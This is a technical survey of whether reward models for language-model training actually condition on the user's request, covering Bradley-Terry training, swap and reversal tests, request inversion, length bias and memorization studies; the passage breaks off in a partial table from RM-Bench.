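# Do reward models use the request when they judge a response?

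## What a reward model is given, and what using the request would mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a request and a language model's response to it, and returns a number that is meant to estimate how good a person would judge the response to be. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers. "Request" here means everything that comes before the response: the user's message, any earlier turns of the conversation and any instructions from the system's operator. Most papers call this the prompt.

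The score is supposed to measure how well the response serves the request, but the design does not guarantee this. A network that receives both texts could compute the score from the response alone, by rewarding length or a confident tone, and still agree with human judges much of the time. How much real reward models do this matters when the right response depends on the request, such as when a user asks for a brief answer, or when a chatbot should refuse a dangerous request but answer a harmless one with similar wording.

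### From comparisons to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons in which annotators see a request and two responses to it, and mark which response is better. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a large public dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, contains 40,476 of these comparisons. The requests come from logs of real chatbot conversations, and two different language models responded to each one. Three to five people rated each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), and the final score is the average of the three ratings that agreed most. With earlier turns included, a request averages 2,638 characters and a response 1,695, so the request makes up most of the text that a reward model processes.

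Only some of what these annotators judge depends on the request. Wang and colleagues told annotators of non-English examples to mark down a response in the wrong language, which usually requires reading the request. Annotators of programming examples had to check whether the code contained enough comments, which they could do from the code alone. A single label combines both kinds of judgement, and a standard reward model is trained on the label without the reasons behind it.

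Labels are also relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Lambert also describes a pair in which the request is meant to decide the winner. The user asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A developer can create the pair by running a language model twice, once with the rule about the letter and once without, and marking the poem written with the rule as the winner. The request stored with the pair has to include the rule, since otherwise it would not explain the label. But Lambert thought the rule-following poem was better anyway, so a scorer with no access to the request might well pick it.

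The usual reward model is a language model with a different last layer. Request and response go in as one continuous text. A small added layer, the "linear head", then turns the network's internal state at the end of that text into a single number, $r(x, y)$, for request $x$ and response $y$. Training fits these numbers to the labels with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is

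$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap, and its sign shows which response the model prefers. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of +1 means a 73% chance that the first response wins. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the gap, as Lambert notes. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), the first benchmark for reward models, also uses only relative scores. It counts a success whenever the better response gets the higher score under the same request, by any margin.

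Developers use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a request and the system returns the highest-scoring one, without any further training. Developers also use the scores to filter data, keeping high-scoring responses as examples for further training. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, lists this method as rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

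Best-of-N depends only on how the scores rank responses to the same request. Some reinforcement learning methods come close to this. GRPO, a common algorithm, subtracts the average score of several responses to one request from each response's score, so any amount common to all the scores cancels out. A filter that applies one cut-off across many requests also depends on the level of the scores.

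For mathematics and code, developers can often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Open-ended work such as advice or fiction has no such checker, and *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) concludes that gains there require a reward model. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) lists learned reward models among the current methods for open-ended tasks, but notes that developers increasingly train on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading a response.

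### Scalar models, judges, and models for reasoning

The model just described, which outputs a single number, is a scalar reward model, and most of the evidence on the use of requests concerns this kind. A generative judge is a language model that receives the request, one or more responses and written instructions for judging, and gives its verdict in words. One widely copied set of instructions, which Lambert reproduces, tells the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions and not to let length influence the choice. This explicitly tells the judge to use the request, but its verdict may still depend on other things. Developers can also train generative judges. *RRC* (2026) trained scalar and generative reward models on the same preference data, and also trained the generative ones on the annotators' written feedback as reasoning.

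Two other kinds of reward model are used for reasoning tasks. An outcome reward model estimates the probability that a solution's final answer will be correct, and makes this estimate at every token (a word or piece of a word) of the solution. It is trained on single solutions marked right or wrong, so it doesn't need pairs. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, given the problem and the steps before it. For both, the request is the problem, so a flawless solution to a different problem should score badly.

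### Relevance detection and conditional ranking

A reward model can use the request in two ways. In relevance detection, it gives a lower score to a response that is unrelated to the request. In conditional ranking, it changes the order of two on-topic responses when the request changes which one is better. A reward model can do relevance detection without conditional ranking.

A simple scorer might give a response 5 points for being on topic, plus 2 points if it is long or 1 point if it is short. If a user asks how vaccines work, an accurate long answer gets 7 points and an accurate short one gets 6. If the same two answers are paired with a request for a pasta recipe, both lose 5 points. If the user instead asks for a one-sentence explanation of how vaccines work, the answers get 7 and 6 again, so the long one still scores higher even though the user wanted a short one.

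| Request | Long answer | Short answer | Reward gap | Which should win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | 7 | 6 | +1 | Depends on the user |
| Give me a pasta recipe | 2 | 1 | +1 | Neither fits |
| How do vaccines work? One sentence only | 7 | 6 | +1 | Short |

The scores lose 5 points, most of their value, under the wrong request, so this scorer detects relevance. But it does not rank the answers conditionally on the request, because the long answer always scores 1 point higher than the short one, even when the user asked for one sentence and the long answer fails to comply.

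A hypothetical request-blind scorer sees only the response and gives 2 points for a long answer and 1 for a short one. Its gap is also +1 in every row. The two scorers rank responses the same way when both responses are on topic. They can differ when exactly one is off topic. The first scorer puts a short relevant answer (6 points) above a long irrelevant one (2 points), while the request-blind scorer puts the long one first. Detecting off-topic answers is useful, but probably less useful than the 5-point drop suggests, because a competent language model rarely strays off topic when it writes several responses to one request.

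The ranking can depend on the request only if the score includes a term that changes the gap between the two responses when the request changes. If the scorer added 3 points to a short answer whenever the user asked for one sentence, the scores in the last row would be 7 and 9, a gap of −2.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, give a formal version of a related distinction. They write the score as a sum,

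$$r(x, y) = r_1(x, y) + r_2(y),$$

where the "prompt-free reward" $r_2$ depends on the response only and the "prompt-related reward" $r_1$ depends on both texts. In the vaccine example the points for length are $r_2$ and the points for being on topic are $r_1$. The reward gap splits in the same way, and since both answers get the same 5 points for topic, $r_1$ contributes 5 − 5 = 0 to it. So the prompt-related part can be most of a score and none of the preference.

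The more relevant response can be the worse one. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well a response matches its request by training a decoder to recover a numerical representation of the request from the response. They observe that this measure can rate a dangerous answer to a harmful request as more relevant than a refusal. For pairs of responses in general, the one it rated as the better match was the one people preferred about half the time, no better than guessing.

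### What removal, swap and reversal tests measure

A removal test scores responses with the request deleted or replaced by a neutral instruction. If the preference stays the same, the responses alone were enough to produce it. Without the request, the example scorer has nothing to match the topic against, so it scores the two responses 2 and 1, and its preference doesn't change. The test does not show what a model does when the request is present, since a model could use the request and still reach the same preference. The result also depends on the data. If the better response in most pairs can be identified from the responses alone, even a perfect judge would lose little accuracy without the request.

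A swap test replaces the request with one from another example, as with the pasta recipe. The fall in the scores measures relevance detection, while the change in the reward gap shows whether the preference depends on the request. Mao and colleagues measure the change in the gap by recomputing it for a pair under other requests from the same dataset. A gap that hardly changes suggests that the responses alone determine it. But it is unclear how large the gap should be after a swap, because a clear answer about vaccines may still deserve a higher score than a garbled one, even though neither helps someone who wants a recipe. A swap test is therefore strong evidence about relevance detection and weaker evidence about conditional ranking.

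A reversal test measures conditional ranking directly by scoring the same pair of responses under two requests that call for opposite preferences, such as one for a detailed explanation and one for a single sentence. Barring ties, a request-blind scorer gets exactly one of the two requests right, and so does the example scorer, even though it is sensitive to topic. *RMGAP* (2026) uses the same design with four responses in different styles, and has a language model write a request to suit each one. In one case about the meaning of "armed robbery", a terse, formal response is matched with a request for a precise legal definition, and a longer, chatty one with a request for an explanation to teenagers at a community safety workshop. A request-blind scorer would choose the same response for all four requests and be right once.

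Someone has to write the requests for a reversal test, and these requests tend to state the preference openly. Ordinary users often don't state theirs, so it has to be inferred from who they seem to be or what they said earlier. A reward model could pass a reversal test with explicit instructions and still miss preferences that users only imply.

### Responses reveal their requests

A response often reveals what the request was, which further complicates removal tests. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) gives a minimal example, in which one may guess from the output "Bogota" that the question was about the capital of Colombia. A longer response usually reveals more. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (2024) recovered close approximations of requests, including the hidden instructions of commercial chatbot apps, from only the text that the models produced for ordinary queries.

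That method combined many outputs, but a single output can be enough to recover the request. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, trained a model to generate text backwards, from a response to the request before it. On 100 test requests to a small Qwen chat model, it reproduced about 65% of them word for word from a single response. When the responses came from a Llama model instead, exact matches fell to 17%, but similarity in meaning barely changed (84% against 86%). Short or uninformative outputs reveal less about the request, a limit that *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) reports for its own method.

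The best evidence on whether a model judging answers uses such clues comes from multiple-choice exams. Language models often beat chance when they see the answer options without the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested whether models do this by using superficial cues in the options or by working out the missing question, and found that they sometimes work out the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) examined the written reasoning of newer models, which sometimes included a guess at the question. On ARC, a set of school science questions, these guesses matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time when the model chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one.

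Deleting the request therefore does not necessarily remove the information in it. A reward model that does well in a removal test may be rewarding response-only features such as length, or it may be inferring the request from the response and judging the response against it. The exam evidence only partly applies to scalar reward models, which score each response separately. An exam-taker sees all the options together and can work out what question would produce them, and a judge that compares two responses is in a similar position.

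A response nearly always reveals the topic of the request, but it reveals a constraint mainly when it follows it. A poem whose every sentence starts with g suggests that somebody asked for that, but five paragraphs on vaccines don't show that the user wanted one sentence. Removing the request therefore takes away little of the information needed for relevance detection and more of the information needed for conditional ranking. Reversal tests avoid this problem because they change the request and keep the responses fixed. What the responses reveal is the same under both requests, so it cannot explain a change in their order.

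## Why preference training does not force a model to read the request

The standard loss for training reward models contains no term that penalizes a model for ignoring the request. It is the negative log-likelihood of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $y_w$ is the response that the annotators preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the dataset. Each pair affects the loss only through its reward gap. A gap of 0 costs 0.69, a gap of +1 costs 0.31 and a gap of +3 costs 0.05. So the loss falls whenever the winner's lead grows, and it falls by the same amount whether the lead comes from following the user's instructions or from being longer.

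When the preferred response already scores higher because of its length, training also has less left to correct. Training pushes a pair's two scores apart with a strength of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 at a gap of 0 and about 0.05 at a gap of +3. Once a response-only feature such as length has produced a gap of +3, the pair has about a tenth of the influence on training that it had at 0. Mao and colleagues call this gradient saturation.

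### One request per pair

A reward model would have more reason to use the request if the data showed the same two responses under different requests. Suppose annotators compared a long and a short answer about vaccines, and preferred the long one for an open question and the short one for a request that asked for one sentence. A model that ignores the request gives the two answers the same score gap $g$ both times, so its average loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[-\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g)]$. The minimum is about 0.69, at $g = 0$, which is no better than a coin flip. A model that uses the request can get both cases right and bring the loss close to zero.

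Ordinary preference data rarely contain such cases. A developer samples two responses to a request, collects a label and moves on to the next request. Mao and colleagues point out that the space of possible responses is far larger than any dataset, so different examples typically contain different pairs. If no response occurs twice, a scorer that ignores the request can in principle get almost zero training loss by giving every winner a high score and every loser a low one. This would be memorization and would fail on new pairs.

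Statisticians developed the Bradley-Terry model for contestants who meet repeatedly. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) shows how different reward model training is. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers of competing language models, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 each. Reward model data typically have only N/2 comparisons for N responses, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N comparisons. The network therefore has to predict scores from features that many examples share. Every response has a length and a format, but only a few requests ask for a single sentence, so the network probably gets far more training signal about length than about following that instruction.

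The same pair doesn't have to appear under two requests, though. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse the problem with tools from causal inference. One condition that guarantees reliable conclusions is positivity, which means that every combination of request and responses has some chance of appearing in the data. Real datasets fall far short of this. A weaker version requires only that every combination of underlying features can appear. For example, a summary should be more concise than a piece of creative writing, and a model can learn this from different pairs, as long as the data include concise and wordy responses to both kinds of task. Even then, a request-blind scorer could often tell a summary from a story from the response alone, though it would have more trouble with a constraint that neither response reveals.

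Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also show that a model can neglect one part of its input when another part predicts it. They used a version of HH-RLHF, a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with labels for two objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward models received the objective along with the dialogue, as they might receive a system instruction. In the original data, the user's message nearly determines the objective, because some messages ask for help and others try to provoke harmful behaviour. When each type of message always appeared with the same objective in training, accuracy on test examples with the opposite pairing was just under 55%, little better than guessing. Accuracy improved when the training data contained a greater mix of pairings. A model that uses the user's message may therefore still ignore an instruction that accompanies it.

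### The causal graph and its proof

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) makes the argument more formally, using a causal graph with six quantities: the request $X$, the responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, a "contextual signal" $S$, a "context-free artifact" $A$ and the label $C$. The signal $S$ measures how much better one response meets the user's needs, and has arrows from $X$, $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. The artifact $A$ covers length, bold text and stock phrases such as "Sure, here is the response:", and has arrows only from $Y_1$ and $Y_2$. Another arrow runs from $S$ to $C$.

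There may also be an arrow from $A$ to $C$, which would mean that the artifact itself influences the preference. Traditional reward model training cannot always distinguish a world with this arrow from one without it (Proposition 3.1 of the paper).

The proof gives a case in which the two worlds look identical. Leaving out a noise term, it sets the probability that the first response wins to $\sigma(\beta_s S + \beta_a A + \alpha)$, so that $\beta_a = 0$ means the artifact has no influence. It then assumes that $S$ and $A$ are perfectly correlated, $A = bS + a$ with $b > 0$. In that case

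$$\beta_s S + \alpha = (\beta_s - b)\,S + A + (\alpha - a).$$

The artifact has a weight of 0 on the left side and 1 on the right, but both sides give the same probability for every example, so no amount of this kind of data could show which is correct.

The algebra is right, and since the proposition only says "not always", one case is enough to prove it. But the case is unlikely, because it requires the better response to be the longer one in every pair, by a margin exactly proportional to its advantage in quality. It also conflicts with Liu and colleagues' earlier assumption of faithfulness, which holds that two quantities are independent in the data only if the graph implies it. If $S$ fixes $A$ completely, then $A$ adds no information about the label once $S$ is known, so the label is independent of $A$ given $S$ even when the graph has an arrow from $A$ to $C$. The example in the proof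 therefore falls outside the paper's stated scope.

Liu and colleagues also give a more realistic example, in which 80% of winning responses are longer than their rivals. A model can then get 80% accuracy by counting tokens, but the remaining 20% of pairs are evidence against the length rule. A model that uses only length does best by giving the longer response a lead of log 4, or about 1.39, which corresponds to a probability of 80% and an average loss of 0.50. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference then has a size of 0.8 for each pair the model gets wrong, against 0.2 for each pair it gets right. Training therefore still puts considerable pressure on the model to use something beyond length. That might be the request, but it might also be another response-only feature or memorized details of particular responses.

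Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied the cases between zero and perfect correlation. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate ratings for several qualities of each response, and defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness plus three quarters instruction-following. They then trained Bradley-Terry models on subsets with different correlations between the two ratings, and tested each model on new examples with the same correlation and on examples with a negative correlation.

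| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changes, while accuracy on data that break the correlation falls by almost 7 points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call this a statistical problem that unlimited data would remove, and they consider perfect correlation unrealistic. Their experiment concerns correlated qualities in general and doesn't isolate use of the request, but it suggests that the confusion in the proof of Proposition 3.1 also occurs in milder forms.

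The sparseness of the data is a better argument for the proposition than perfect correlation. If every pair of responses occurs with exactly one request, the pair determines the request. Within the training data, $S$ is therefore a function of the two responses, even though its definition also involves $X$, and any explanation of the labels in terms of $S$ has an equivalent in terms of the responses alone. This holds even if length and quality are only weakly correlated. But the equivalent may amount to a huge lookup table, and neural networks learn some functions more easily than others. Which explanation a network learns depends on its architecture and starting point as well as on the data.

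### When the raters neglect the request

In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) finds a similar ambiguity in the labels themselves. In Xing's model, the log-odds that a rater picks one response over another are $\eta + \beta\Delta$. Here $\Delta$ is the difference in value that careful study would reveal, $\beta$ is the rater's attention, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the three, because for any proposed values and levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the observed choices exactly.

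Unlike the proof in *RRM*, this one doesn't require a perfect correlation. But it allows a separate default for every pair, which gives it as many free quantities as observations, so a perfect fit is unsurprising. The paper also has a more informative special case, in which the raters' taste for a format adds a fixed bonus to each response. Bradley-Terry scores can then absorb the bonus with no error. Suppose one response is better by 1 point and the other has a format that raters like by 2 points. With $\beta = 1$, the worse response leads by 1 point, and the fitted scores reproduce this lead exactly. In such a case the model has learned the labels correctly, and the raters are the ones who neglected the request.

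### Splitting a reward gap in two

Mao and colleagues try to measure how much of a learned gap depends on the request. Many choices of $r_1$ and $r_2$ in their sum $r_1(x, y) + r_2(y)$ give the same score, because $r_1$ may be any function of both texts. They choose among them by requiring that, without the request-free part, the model favours neither response on average. For a pair with reward gap $\Delta r(x)$ under request $x$, the request-free part $d$ is the number that solves

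$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x) - d\big)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where the average runs over the requests that might have led to these two responses. Suppose there are three such requests, all equally likely, with gaps of +3, +1 and −1. The solution is $d = 1$:

| Request | Reward gap | Gap minus d | Logistic of the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +2 | 0.88 |
| B | +1 | 0 | 0.50 |
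| C | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |

The last column averages 0.5, as required. Under request B, the preference comes entirely from the request-free part. Under request C, the request-related part of −2 outweighs the request-free part of +1 and reverses the order. In general, Mao and colleagues find $d$ by binary search. The average falls steadily as $d$ rises, so testing the midpoint of an interval shows which half contains the solution.

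Here $d$ also equals the plain average of the three gaps, but only because the gaps are symmetric. Mao and colleagues explain why a plain average of scores can mislead. Suppose that under 0.1% of requests the first response scores a million and the second scores 0, and that under all other requests they score 0 and 1. The first response has a far higher average, 1,000 against 0.999, even though the second wins under 99.9% of requests. The logistic condition gives a $d$ of about −1, in favour of the second response, because each request can contribute at most its own weight to the average.

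The result depends heavily on those weights. Mao and colleagues base them on how likely a language model would be to write both responses to each request. For datasets where they can't compute this, they give the pair's own request a fixed weight $p$ and divide the rest equally among randomly drawn requests. If A is the pair's own request, $p = 1/3$ gives $d = 1$, $p = 0.8$ gives a $d$ of about 2.6, and $p = 1$ gives $d = 3$. At $p = 1$ the whole gap counts as request-free by construction, even for a model that uses the request perfectly. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. For long responses, exact probabilities would probably also put nearly all the weight on the pair's own request, since a language model would almost never write a full answer about vaccines when asked for a recipe. So a large $d$ is not enough to show that a model ignores the request.

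The additive form is the main limitation that Mao and colleagues concede. In their example, a response's score is its length relative to the average, multiplied by 1.0 if it is the better response to the request or 0.1 if it is the worse. If one response is twice the average length, the other is half the average, and the long one is better, the scores are 2 and 0.05, a gap of +1.95. If the short one is better, they are 0.2 and 0.5, a gap of −0.3. With equal weights, the split gives $d = 0.825$ and request-related remainders of ±1.125, and none of these numbers matches either factor. In a simulation with scores of this kind, $d$ still tended to be lower for pairs in which the shorter response had won. So the split can help select training examples, which is how Mao and colleagues use it, but they don't use the request-related part as a score.

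They also tested training data on which a scorer that ignores the request cannot do well. They took pairs from SHP, a public preference dataset, and added copies with the label reversed and an instruction in the request to make the response as short or as long as possible. A model with 1 billion parameters, trained on this mixture in the ordinary way, still developed score gaps that were mostly request-free by their measure. Its average accuracy on RewardBench was 46.4%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained only on the original data. Unlike the size of the request-free part, this drop in accuracy does not depend on the weights. A small model may not reach the lowest possible training loss when doing so requires using the request.

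### Scores under different requests

A reward model can add any term $f(x)$ that depends only on the request without changing the loss, because the term is added to both scores in a pair and cancels out of the gap between them. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states this as a proposition about the preference likelihood. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) treats two reward functions that differ only by such a term as equivalent. It also proves that they lead to the same optimal language model in the usual form of reinforcement learning, which limits how far the model may move from its starting point.

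Raw scores from different requests need not be comparable. A reward model could add 10 points to every response to a cooking question without increasing the training loss, and a bad recipe would then outscore an excellent answer about vaccines. Developers often shift the scores so that they average zero over the dataset, but this subtracts the same constant from every score, so the differences between requests remain.

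This also complicates swap tests. When a response moves from request $x$ to request $x'$, its score changes by $f(x') - f(x)$, plus any change due to how well it fits the request. If a test shuffles the requests within a dataset, these terms cancel in the average, but they can distort any single comparison. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of how well scores can be compared across requests, found signs of such terms in two of seven reward models. When the same fixed reply replaced the real response, these two models still scored it higher with the original request than with any of three related ones in 43% and 47% of cases, compared with 25% by chance. The other five models were at chance.

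Comparing responses to different requests would constrain $f(x)$, because it would no longer cancel. Sun and colleagues see no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same request. In their simulations, which used another reward model in place of annotators, comparisons across requests produced better reward models, mainly when the responses to a single request were too similar to be informative.

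### Does attention to the request fade?

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, blames the architecture rather than the loss or the data discussed so far. Attention is how a network draws information from other tokens when it processes one. Zang trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, divided each combined text of request and response into ten equal stages, and measured how attention accumulated across them. Attention grew fairly steadily when the model ranked a pair correctly, but jumped in the late stages when it ranked a pair incorrectly. When Zang masked the text progressively from the front, accuracy stayed stable until about 80% of the text was gone, then dropped sharply.

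Zang attributes this to causal attention, the standard design in language models, and argues that it prevents interaction with earlier tokens. That seems backwards, because causal attention lets each token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. In the model Zang describes, the score comes from the last token, which can draw on the whole request. Causal attention does prevent the request's tokens from drawing on the response, which may make it harder to compare the two, but the score can still depend on the request.

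The masking result suggests that the end of the text is often enough to identify the preferred response in HH-RLHF, as expected if most preferences in the data can be inferred from the responses alone. However, the ten stages don't line up with the boundary between request and response, so the experiment doesn't show how much the request contributes. Low attention to the request late in the text is also weak evidence that the model ignores it, because the response's tokens may already have picked up information from the request in earlier layers.

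Zang proposes training the reward model to imitate the attention of a smaller network that reads in both directions. Removing the part of this training that concerns attention within a text lowered the average win rate by 8.3 points, while removing the part that concerns attention between the two responses lowered it by 2.4 points. Zang concludes that attending to the request matters more than comparing the responses token by token. But attention within a text also includes attention from one part of the response to another, so the 8.3-point drop may have little to do with the request.

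### What the base model already knows

These arguments show that the loss permits a reward model to ignore the request and that typical data provide few examples that would rule this out, but not that reward models actually do ignore it. As *Direct Preference Optimization* describes, developers often build the reward model from a language model they have already fine-tuned. That language model has learned to predict responses from requests, so its internal state probably encodes a good deal about how the two fit together. Preference training can use this information wherever it helps predict the labels, for instance when the losing response breaks an explicit instruction.

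Relevance detection is a useful test of this idea because the loss does little to teach it directly. Both responses in an ordinary pair answer the same request, so points for relevance cancel out of the gap between their scores, and Liu and colleagues note that traditional training never pairs responses with a request from another example. Yet reward models do detect relevance. When scoring the real response, the two models in which *Poolwise* found signs of request-only terms preferred the original request to related ones in 94 to 97% of cases, far more often than they did otherwise. A small model of 0.6 billion parameters, trained for the study with a Bradley-Terry loss, also scored responses 2.34 standardized units higher under their own requests than under mismatched ones. This ability most likely comes from the base model.

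Conditional ranking, where the order of two answers depends on the request, is harder to predict from theory. A base model may well represent the difference between a request for one sentence and an open question, but the reward model's ranking changes only if training gives that difference enough weight to overcome a general preference for longer answers. The form of the loss doesn't determine that weight, which depends on the data and the base model.

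## Length, formatting and tone in the scores

Length is the most studied of the features that a scorer could judge from the response alone. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to general questions, Stack has technical questions with upvotes in place of judgements, and RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote one good reply and one deliberately unhelpful one. For each request, they sampled eight responses and measured the correlation between length and score, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. The average was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Because each group of eight answers the same request, these figures can't come from some questions attracting both longer answers and higher scores.

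In *Loose lips sink ships*, from the same month, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) plotted the scores that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF gave to 4,000 outputs against their length, and saw a similar upward trend. In their example of what this can lead to, a user asked a chatbot to use the saying "a stitch in time saves nine" in a sentence. The chatbot wrote one sentence before reinforcement learning and two afterwards.

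Singhal and colleagues measured this lengthening. Reinforcement learning increased the average output from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To see how much of the rise in score came from length, they sorted outputs into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the rise within each bin. The rise within bins was 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the outputs from before and after training barely overlapped in length. In a more conservative training run, with more overlap, it was 15%.

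They then replaced the learned reward model with a formula,

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|,$$

which is highest when a response has the target length $L$ (156 tokens for WebGPT). This is a real request-blind scorer. The table shows how often the trained models beat the original model, according to a panel of simulated annotators built from OpenAI models. The last column involves no training, and simply takes the longest of eight outputs from the original model.

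| Dataset | Learned reward model | Length formula | Longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The simulated annotators may favour long answers, but this can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the models trained on the formula wrote shorter outputs than the longest-of-eight method and still won more often.

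A formula that ignores the request can work this well because the language model being trained still reads the request. Training also penalized the model for moving far from its original version, which probably kept the answers relevant and coherent. Without the penalty, the formula's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though it hardly changed on Stack. So an improvement after reinforcement learning is poor evidence that the reward model used the request. But the experiment doesn't show that the learned reward models ignored it, since two scorers can produce similar win rates for different reasons.

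### When a preference for length shows neglect of the request

A reward model could use the request correctly and still give scores that correlate strongly with length. Suppose 5 out of 100 requests are for a short answer, and the model's scores have a correlation with length of −0.8 on those 5 and 0.8 on the other 95. The average is 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.72, the same as Singhal and colleagues found on WebGPT. A model that ignores the request and has a correlation of 0.72 everywhere would have the same average. The two models differ clearly only on the 5 requests for a short answer, which have little influence on the average.

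When the user hasn't said anything about length, a longer answer may well be better because it is more complete. A reward model's preference for longer answers therefore shows that it neglects the request only if the preference persists when the request calls for brevity. A reversal test could check this, but neither Singhal and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues ran one. They scored naturally varying responses to ordinary requests, most of which probably didn't specify a length.

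The studies still show roughly how strong the general preference for length is, which is what an instruction to be brief has to outweigh.

### Long answers, short answers and memorization

Extra length seems to raise the score more when the response is short. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from the number of tokens alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then became much flatter and in some cases fell slightly.

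A sensible judge could produce a curve like this, since very short replies often leave something out and extra detail adds less as an answer grows. But a single curve for all requests gives a 20-token reply the same predicted score whether the user asked a yes-or-no question or wanted a travel plan. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that users sometimes ask for longer answers, so part of the correlation may be legitimate.

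In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) investigated which preferences a reward model can predict for new examples and which it gets right only after training on them. They trained a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each of 25 overlapping subsets of the data, with each pair of responses appearing in 20 of the subsets. They measured memorization as the average probability the models gave to the correct preference when the pair was in their training data, minus the average when it wasn't. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 would score 0.6.

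Verhoeven and colleagues applied this to two datasets of human preferences, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000 pairs), and related the results to 84 features of the responses. The models usually predicted a preference for the longer or more complex response without having seen the pair, but tended to need memorization when people preferred the simpler one. In PRISM, the most heavily memorized pairs typically had a short winning response, sometimes a single word. The models also generalized well to pairs in which the winner complied with the user, but had to memorize those in which people preferred a refusal.

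This is probably the most suggestive evidence from natural data that reward models are weak at conditional ranking. People often prefer a one-word answer or a refusal because of something in the request, and a model that had learned the reason should be able to apply it to new examples. However, Verhoeven and colleagues did not vary the requests or separate those that called for brevity from the rest. Some short responses may have won because of individual users' tastes, which the request may not reveal. The results are also associations, not causal estimates, although a larger model from the same family led to the same conclusions.

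Length was not the strongest predictor of memorization in either dataset. In PRISM, whose responses came from 21 language models, the strongest predictor apart from how strongly the user preferred the winner was which model wrote each response. The reward models had no access to the models' names, so they must have used differences in style. They gave higher scores to the styles of models that people also tended to prefer, and did badly on unseen pairs in which a usually less popular model had won. In Community, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from users with less education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret this as memorization of how the dataset was built.

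### Edits that change one feature

Correlations across natural responses can't separate length from the things that usually accompany it, such as extra facts, so several studies edit the responses. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has a right and a wrong answer to each of about 1,300 requests about facts, mathematics, code and safety. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

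In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat that mentions quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Padding the wrong sentence with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised its score to 4.66.

The benchmark compares right and wrong answers in every combination of styles. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models in three situations, and of a hypothetical scorer that considers only style and always favours detail and formatting.

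| Scorer | Right answer has the richer style | Same style | Wrong answer has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style-only scorer | 100% | 50% | 0% |
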